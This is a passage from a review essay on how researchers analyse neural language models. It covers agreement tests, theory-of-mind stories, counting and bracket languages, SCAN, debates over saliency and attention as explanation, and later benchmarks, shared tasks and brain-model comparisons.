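An LSTM trained directly on the English task had been right in more than 99% of cases. The high score for the dative is misleading. The network found only 54.9% of datives, but they are so rare that a network that always answered "absent" would also score well.

Alishahi and colleagues raise the possibility that popular network designs suit English better than other languages. The experiment can't establish this, because the Basque task is sometimes impossible. Speakers often leave out the ergative because the verb already indicates its number, so hiding the verb removes that information. In 55% of the sentences whose verb marked a third-person plural ergative, no word had the matching plural ending. But the absolutive is rarely missing, and its score was still well below the English one.

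Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed a fairer task. They left the verbs visible, removed the relevant noun endings and trained the network to restore them. The F-scores for individual endings ranged from 65.0 to 85.5 out of 100. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), the network did better when a noun belonged to the closest verb, which suggests that it relied partly on closeness. But the two groups of nouns also differed in their distance from their verbs, so the researchers did not draw a causal conclusion.

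### A test designed for children

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. To say where Sally will look for it, the child has to understand that Sally has a false belief. This takes theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, which most children have by age five. Questions about what one person thinks another believes are harder, and children can answer them at six or seven.

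At the workshop, Burns and colleagues used a written version of such tests to study a memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and uses attention to find the relevant ones. The same five researchers describe the dataset and test a wider range of networks in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018). In a typical story, Sally leaves the kitchen and Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. The questions are where Sally will look for the milk, where Anne thinks Sally will look, where the milk is now and where it was at the beginning. The last two test basic comprehension of the story.

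The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each network. The researchers required more than 95% on every kind of question.

| Network | One episode per story | Several episodes | Several episodes, with irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Memory network with a separate memory for each character | 100% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 100% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
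| Relation network | 100% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

These failures were not all about beliefs. The recurrent entity network fell short only on the question of where the milk had been at the beginning, which requires no theory of mind. When Nematzadeh and colleagues reduced the basic memory network's memory from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy on the question about Sally's false belief rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. The smaller memory held at most two episodes, so the network had less to mix up. The network's main difficulty was evidently finding the right part of the story.

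Large language models have since surpassed these results. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did substantially better than earlier models on Sally-Anne tests. This included the version about what one character thinks another believes, although one error came from merging what two characters knew. The reasoning models made no mistakes on short stories involving lies, jokes and misunderstandings, but some had slightly more trouble with sarcasm and double bluffs.

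### Counting letters

Researchers also train networks on synthetic languages, which are sets of strings that follow known rules. This gives them full control over the training data and removes clues from word meaning. In one of the simplest, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". A network has to count to recognize these strings at any length.

In an invited talk at the workshop, Yoav Goldberg presented a study of this ability, *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018). In theory, recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, but the proof assumes numbers with unlimited precision. With the limited precision of real computers, the LSTM and the GRU differ in how they update their memory:

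LSTM: new memory = f × old memory + i × new value

GRU: new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × new value

In both designs, the new value lies between −1 and 1, and the gates f, i and z lie between 0 and 1. The LSTM can set both its gates to 1, then add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. For "aaabbb", its memory goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the final zero means that there are as many a's as b's. The GRU can only take a weighted average of the old memory and the new value, so its memory stays between −1 and 1. It has to fit all its counts into that range, where they soon become hard to tell apart.

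Weiss and colleagues trained both networks on strings with up to 100 a's. The LSTM recognized the language up to 256 a's. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at 39 a's, well within its training range. On a test set of random strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

The LSTM's counting wasn't perfect either. It might add 0.99 for an a and subtract 0.98 for a b, for example, and these differences add up. How high LSTMs can count can also vary a lot between experiments. Linzen and colleagues mention a 2001 study in which LSTMs trained on at most ten a's handled up to 1,000.

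### Matching brackets

A program cannot check strings with two kinds of bracket by counting alone. "[{}]" is correct and "[{]}" is not, although both contain the same number of each bracket. The program can instead use a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. It stores each opening bracket and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives.

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, trained LSTMs to predict which kind of closing bracket comes next. With 50 units, the error rate was 0.38%. They then left some distances between matching brackets out of the training data and tested the network on those too. In the easiest version, they trained on distances of 2, 6, 10 and so on and tested on the ones in between. A network with ten units made 5.4 times as many errors on the new distances. It did much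 worse, or failed completely, when the new distances were longer than any in training.

Alishahi and colleagues write that the networks generalized poorly to longer strings, but all the strings in the study's main corpus had 100 characters. The distance between matching brackets and the depth of their nesting changed instead.

The LSTM learned to retain more information about brackets that still mattered for later predictions than about those that didn't. A pair of brackets stops mattering once it is closed. A second network, trained to recover the fourth-to-last bracket from the LSTM's representations, was wrong in less than 1.8% of cases when that bracket still mattered and in 33% when it didn't. Still, Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the LSTM had learned a statistical approximation instead of the rules.

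An obvious remedy is to give the network a stack. Alishahi and colleagues describe a study by Hao and colleagues in which such networks produced easily readable records of how they used the stack. But when an LSTM controlled the stack, it made little use of it, apparently because it could rely on its own memory instead. A simpler network used the stack more.

Later designs are more powerful in theory. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) proves that for every context-free language, including that of these bracket strings, some network of the type it studies can recognize the language. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

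### New combinations of familiar commands

SCAN, a dataset by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, tests whether a network can combine familiar parts in new ways. The network translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. When researchers divide the commands randomly into training and test sets, recurrent networks score 100%, according to the review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). The same networks fail when "jump" appears only by itself in training and the test contains combinations such as "jump twice".

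*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which Loula, Baroni and Lake presented at the workshop, addresses the possible objection that training included hardly any examples of "jump" in use. It tests new combinations of words that are all well represented in training. For instance, a network learns "walk around left" and "walk right", and then has to carry out "walk around right". The networks showed more signs of systematic generalization in this study, but still did not learn the rules reliably.

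In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings and colleagues found a different problem, that a good score on SCAN could be misleading. Well-tuned networks with attention generalized to some extent, and simpler ones did better, but without combining the parts in any interesting way. When the researchers reversed the task, so that the networks had to produce the command from the actions, the networks generalized poorly.

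### What does failure show?

From these studies, Alishahi and colleagues infer that recurrent networks do well on cases similar to their training data but "do not generalize in the way that a human would". The first claim has good support, but the second needs a comparison with people. In the bracket study, Sennhauser and Berwick assume that a person would understand the task after a few examples, but they didn't test anyone. Gulordava and colleagues did test people on agreement, and their Italian network did almost as well.

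Failure also depends on the combination of network design, training method and data, as Alishahi and colleagues acknowledge, so changing one of these can change the result. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, scored almost 0% on SCAN commands requiring longer action sequences than those in training, because the representations they had learned for each position in a sequence did not generalize to positions beyond the training range. In *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020), networks generalized successfully on both the "jump" and "around right" tests after the researchers added training examples made by recombining existing ones.

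A network's success on a synthetic language is weaker evidence than its failure. The language's designer can include many examples that rule out a shortcut, while real text may contain very few. Most English sentences, for example, have no attractor. A network that learns the right rule from balanced synthetic data might therefore still learn the shortcut from real text.

The 2018 findings also don't all apply equally to today's models. The GRU's difficulty with counting follows from its equations, so it remains true. The scores on Basque, "any", brackets and SCAN come from particular, mostly small recurrent networks, so they don't show the limits of today's large Transformers. The failures on theory-of-mind questions clearly don't apply to the newest models.

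### Speech sounds changed by their neighbours

Alishahi later helped apply the psycholinguistic approach to speech. "Clean pan" often sounds like "cleam pan" because the speaker's lips are already closing for the "p". Listeners usually hear "clean" without noticing the change. Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues investigated whether Wav2Vec2, a speech recognition network with 12 Transformer layers, also corrects for this change in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024).

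They used recordings from an experiment with human listeners. In "cleam pan", the "p" explains why "clean" ends in an "m", but in "cleam spoon" the "s" doesn't. The network wrote the intended consonant more often when the next sound explained the change, as people also tend to do. It still did so in 40% of the cases where the next sound didn't, perhaps because "cleam" isn't a word. When both versions were real words, as with "rum" and "run", it usually wrote the consonant that was spoken.

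People also use the meaning of the surrounding sentences. After a sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity, listeners were more likely to consider "run" when they heard "a quick rum picks you up". That earlier sentence made no real difference to the network, which gave the intended consonant an average probability of 0.14 with it and 0.17 without it.

To find where the correction happens, Pouw and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers to distinguish pairs such as "n" and "m" in each layer. When the network corrected the sound, the classifiers detected "m" in the early and middle layers and "n" in the last ones. When it didn't, they detected "m" throughout.

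The researchers then intervened on the network to find the cause. It had transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. They ran it on "thim leaflet" again, replacing the output of one component at a time with its output for "thim packet". Unlike the nudges of Giulianelli and colleagues, this method inserts values that the network had produced for another recording.

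In the first five layers, replacing the output around the "l" of "leaflet" with the output from the "p" of "packet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". Replacing the output for the whole word had no stronger effect, so the network relied on the single neighbouring sound. In later layers, only changes within "thim" worked, which suggests that the information had already moved there. Two attention heads, which pass information between positions, seemed to have moved it. The early and late layers behaved the same way in other examples, but the attention heads involved varied, so the researchers could not trace the correction to one fixed set of components.

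## What did the report say the field lacked, and has it been supplied?

Alishahi and colleagues closed by asking for agreed ways to evaluate analysis methods, more shared benchmarks and tasks, and more neuroscientists at the workshop. They called evaluation a major challenge for the immediate future. Some submissions had judged a method only by whether its results looked right. This isn't enough, as the methods for explaining a network's decisions show.

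### Which words mattered?

Saliency scores, which rate the influence of each part of the input, can help explain a single prediction, such as why a network called a review negative, or what the model has learned in general. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) draw this distinction in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* and try both kinds of explanation on convolutional networks that sort reviews into positive and negative.

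These networks contain filters that score every sequence of two to four words. Each filter passes on only its highest score, and the network bases its decision on those scores. Earlier explanations highlighted every sequence that scored highest for some filter. But every filter has a highest-scoring sequence, even if nothing in the text matches what it detects. In a positive review with phrases like "fits perfectly" and "very well made", one of the filters for negative language gave its highest score to "looking and offers".

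Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold for each filter, the lowest score above which the filter's class matched the network's decision at least 75% of the time. Setting everything below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the values on film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. An explanation can apparently leave out the sequences that score below the thresholds. Some individual decisions may still have changed, however, because accuracy is an overall figure.

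They explained the model by describing what each filter responds to. One filter gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42 and "is not good" only 1.7, because "not" counted heavily against the phrase. A filter for positive language responded to "go wrong" because Yelp reviewers mostly use those words in "can't go wrong".

A simpler method works with any classifier. One removes a word and measures how far the network's confidence in its answer falls:

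importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, distrusted this measure because networks can be very confident about meaningless text. They instead saved the network's representations of all training examples, found the 75 closest to the new text at each layer, and calculated what share of these neighbours belonged to the predicted class. They counted a word as important if removing it lowered that share.

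In the sentence "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic", the confidence method marked "terribly" as negative, although it strengthens the praise. Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" in front of words like "awesome" in 66 positive examples and ranked all the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 with the confidence method and 7.9 with their own method, which also highlighted fewer words per sentence (3.65 instead of 5.79). They concluded that their explanations matched human perception better.

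That is the kind of evidence Alishahi and colleagues were worried about. If the network did treat "terribly" as a negative word, the odd-looking explanation was correct. The new method also explains a slightly different classifier, which bases its answer on neighbours. The method was more convincing when it exposed a shortcut. In a natural language inference dataset, it ranked "nobody" as the most important word in every contradiction that contained it, even though a careful reader would have to compare the two sentences.

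### Trees from attention weights

In *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, Mareček and Rosa (2018) looked for grammar in a Transformer that translated English into German. They averaged the attention weights of its 16 heads in each layer, combined the layers, and split each sentence repeatedly so that the words within each part attended strongly to one another. The resulting trees often grouped words into clauses and noun phrases as a linguist would. But the study was preliminary, and they examined 42 sentences and reported no scores.

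A year later, Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, built the trees in a new way and measured how well they matched a standard parser's on 1,000 sentences. For English, the trees scored 32.8 out of 100, compared with 22.3 for an untrained Transformer and 26.8 for a fixed tree shape that ignored the words. So the attention weights contained some grammar, but much less than a few good-looking trees might suggest.

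### Plausible and faithful explanations

Some researchers at the workshop did evaluate explanations quantitatively, but they relied on people's ratings. Alishahi and colleagues objected that an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without identifying what caused the model's decision.

Suppose a network classifies the film review "A dull film. 2/10." as negative. One explanation highlights "dull" and another highlights "2/10", and most people would probably prefer the first. Now suppose that deleting "dull" changes nothing, while deleting "2/10" makes the network call the review positive. The first explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but the second is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network reached its decision.

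Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people already understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but they would learn nothing about its reasoning.

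One of the tests they discuss is deleting words, as in the film example. This test assumes that each word contributes independently, which is often false. Wallace and colleagues found that if a review praises a film in four different ways, removing any one of them hardly matters, so a deletion test could wrongly suggest that none of them was important.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought researchers were too quick to reject a method after finding one counterexample. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail somewhere. They asked for graded measures that would show for which models, tasks or inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

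### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed the idea that attention gets around this problem, which had seemed plausible because the weights are part of the network's own computation. (This is Byron Wallace, not the Eric Wallace of the nearest-neighbour study.) They mostly studied LSTMs with one attention layer, which gives each word a weight before the network answers.

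Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the removal of single words. The correlations were weak to moderate, mostly below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Then they changed the weights by hand. In a negative film review containing "what a waste of time", the network had given "waste" a high weight. They found a very different set of weights, emphasizing "was", that led to the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that if such different weights give the same answer, one shouldn't present the original ones as the reason for it.

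Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

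They proposed four tests of their own. The first gave every word the same attention weight. This barely lowered the scores on two news datasets, so the network hardly needed attention there, and those datasets could not be used to settle the question. The score for predicting diabetes from hospital records fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

For the second test, they retrained the network from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies from that alone. On the records of patients without diabetes, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights looked less remarkable.

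For the other two tests, they trained networks to make the same predictions as the original network, but with attention weights as different from the original weights as possible. They then put both sets of weights into a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews from IMDb, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones, so the original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On hospital records about anaemia, though, the altered weights did just as well as the original ones, at 0.932 against 0.931.

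The disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights can help someone who wants to know which words tend to be informative, but finding the cause of one particular decision takes more, and Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't show that the weights provide it. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers cared so much about attention when saliency measures already existed.

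### Following information through a Transformer

Alishahi's later work dealt with a related problem in Transformers, where attention is only one part of each layer. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, including Chrupała and Alishahi, set out to measure how much each word contributes to the representation of another.

In an attention head, every word has a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. The match between one word's query and another's key determines the attention weight α. The head then adds up the values:

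output for word i = α(i,1) × value 1 + α(i,2) × value 2 + ...

A large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is small. Later parts of the layer also change the result. The researchers' method, Value Zeroing, takes both into account:

1. Run the layer normally and save the new representation of word i.
2. Set the value of word j to zero in every head, leaving all the attention weights as they were.
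3. Run the layer again and measure how far the representation of word i has moved.

Deleting word j altogether would also change the attention weights, so one would no longer be measuring the original pattern.

They tested this on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where only "pictures" shows that the missing word is "do" and not "does". BERT, a Transformer language model, chose correctly in 96% of cases. Raw attention weights picked out the deciding word less well than random scores did. Value Zeroing did better than the other methods of this kind in every layer.

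This test assumes that the model uses the word a linguist would use, which is close to judging an explanation by how plausible it seems. The assumption is safer here than usual because no other word in the sentence reveals the answer. The researchers also compared the scores with diagnostic classifiers and ran a separate test of faithfulness, and Value Zeroing did better than the other methods there too.

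*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), by Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, applied the method to texts with several words that reveal a person's gender. To choose between "he" and "she", BERT relied mostly on the first of these words and GPT-2 on the last. The researchers checked this with an intervention that measured how much each word affected the prediction itself.

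### Reading single neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers in a representation. At the 2018 workshop, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez reported a neuron that detected the ends of words in a network that read text letter by letter. Later researchers came to think that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Many began using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time.

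Recent evidence favours neurons again as units of analysis. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for analysis methods, found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for locating the variables a model uses. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative values are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions. Even a readable label for a neuron needs the same faithfulness tests as any other explanation.

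The report's request for agreed evaluation methods has therefore been only partly met. Researchers now have a clear distinction between plausible and faithful explanations and a range of tests, but these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

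### A shared task for analysis methods

BlackboxNLP has met every year since 2018, and in 2025 it held a competition of the kind Alishahi and colleagues had asked for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's two tracks, both of which used the MIB benchmark.

In one track, teams looked for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to produce a certain behaviour. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Others involved arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To test a circuit, the organizers replaced everything outside it with values from an input that had a different answer. If the circuit is complete, this should make little difference. The score is

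f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole network) − m(empty circuit))

where m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer over the other one. If m is 0 for the empty circuit, 3 for the circuit and 4 for the whole network, f is 0.75.

The organizers calculated f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and combined the results in two ways. One measure is higher the more strongly the circuits favour the right answer, even if they favour it more strongly than the whole network does. The other measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the whole network's, so its ideal score is 0.

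Three teams entered eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four existing methods and did best on the first measure. With GPT-2 and the sentence about Mary and John, they scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best standard method. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on the second measure by leaving out connections that helped on some examples and hurt on others. Two of the organizers were on this team, although the scoring used hidden test data.

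Arad and colleagues found "no clear winner", because the best method depended on the measure. They overstate the results when they write that all submissions matched or beat the strongest standard methods. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' method was 0.45 away from the whole network's behaviour, while a standard method was only 0.09 away. Mondorf and colleagues entered results for only three combinations of model and task.

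In the other track, teams tried to find where a network stores a particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. A team proposes a part of the representation, and the organizers replace it with the same part of another city's representation. If that part stores the continent, a model processing Paris should answer "Asia" when the replacement comes from Tokyo. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes as expected.

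Only one team took part. Its two methods extended the best standard one by allowing curved as well as straight-line relations between the numbers. Both raised the average score from 58 to 70 for the country of a city in Llama 3.1. For carrying the one in addition, the simpler method scored 53 and the standard method scored 54.

The organizers warned that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and compared this to the risk that diagnostic classifiers learn the task themselves. The more flexible method did no better overall than the simpler one, which is mildly reassuring, but a high score in this track still doesn't prove that the model contains the variable.

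A common benchmark with hidden test data and a leaderboard that is still open now meets the request for shared tasks. It will become a standard only if more than four teams use it.

### From new methods to checking old ones

Three of the four themes of 2018 are still in BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026), in almost the same words: decoding information from representations, more interpretable architectures, and simplified or formal languages. Neither that call nor BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists the fourth, changing the input, as a separate topic. Both calls add mechanistic interpretability (working out the steps of a network's computation), memorization, and methods that scale to large language models. The 2026 call also lists steering models, their reasoning, and practical uses of interpretability.

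Evaluation has become a subject in its own right. The 2025 call for papers includes the question of how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and the 2026 call has a special track for repeating well-known results with random baselines and reported effect sizes.

For the ninth workshop, scheduled for Budapest in October 2026, BlackboxNLP (2026) also announced a Reproducibility Challenge. Participants choose a published study and test it in one or more of four ways:

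- compare it with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones
- remove parts of the method to see which ones produce the result
- try it on other models, tasks or languages
- use different measures, or have people test whether it is useful in practice

The organizers cite *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* among their reasons, and they welcome negative results. This may improve evaluation more than another leaderboard would. A leaderboard only compares methods with one another, and all of them could be measuring something that an untrained network would also show.

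### Language models and brains

Leila Wehbe's invited talk in 2018 was about using neural networks to model how the brain represents language. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. Researchers run the same text through a language model, then train a linear model to predict the recordings from the language model's representations, just as a diagnostic classifier predicts grammatical labels. If the predictions are also accurate on new text, the representations and the brain activity have something in common.

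At the 2019 workshop, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues presented *Blackbox meets blackbox*, which used representational similarity analysis instead. They compared several language models with one another and with brain scans that Wehbe and colleagues had collected from people reading a story. The scans matched the models' shallow processing, but the researchers found no evidence in the scans of the deeper processing that connects information across sentences.

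More recently, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). They found that a model's similarity to the brain's language areas grows along with its knowledge of grammatical rules, and is less closely linked to its world knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that these brain areas mainly represent the structure of language.

The main objection is that a good match can have a trivial cause. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three datasets from an influential study. Brain recordings change slowly, so moments close together look alike. If researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets, almost every test moment has a near-copy in the training set. With such a split, a feature that captured only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than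 the language models did. A sentence's length and its position in the passage were enough to explain why untrained models had also matched the brain surprisingly well.

Researchers have taken up the questions that Alishahi and colleagues hoped to share with neuroscientists, and they have run into the same need for baselines. But Alishahi and colleagues asked for more neuroscientists to join the workshop. The organizers still invite work inspired by neuroscience, but that doesn't show how many neuroscientists came, so the request has been at best partly met.
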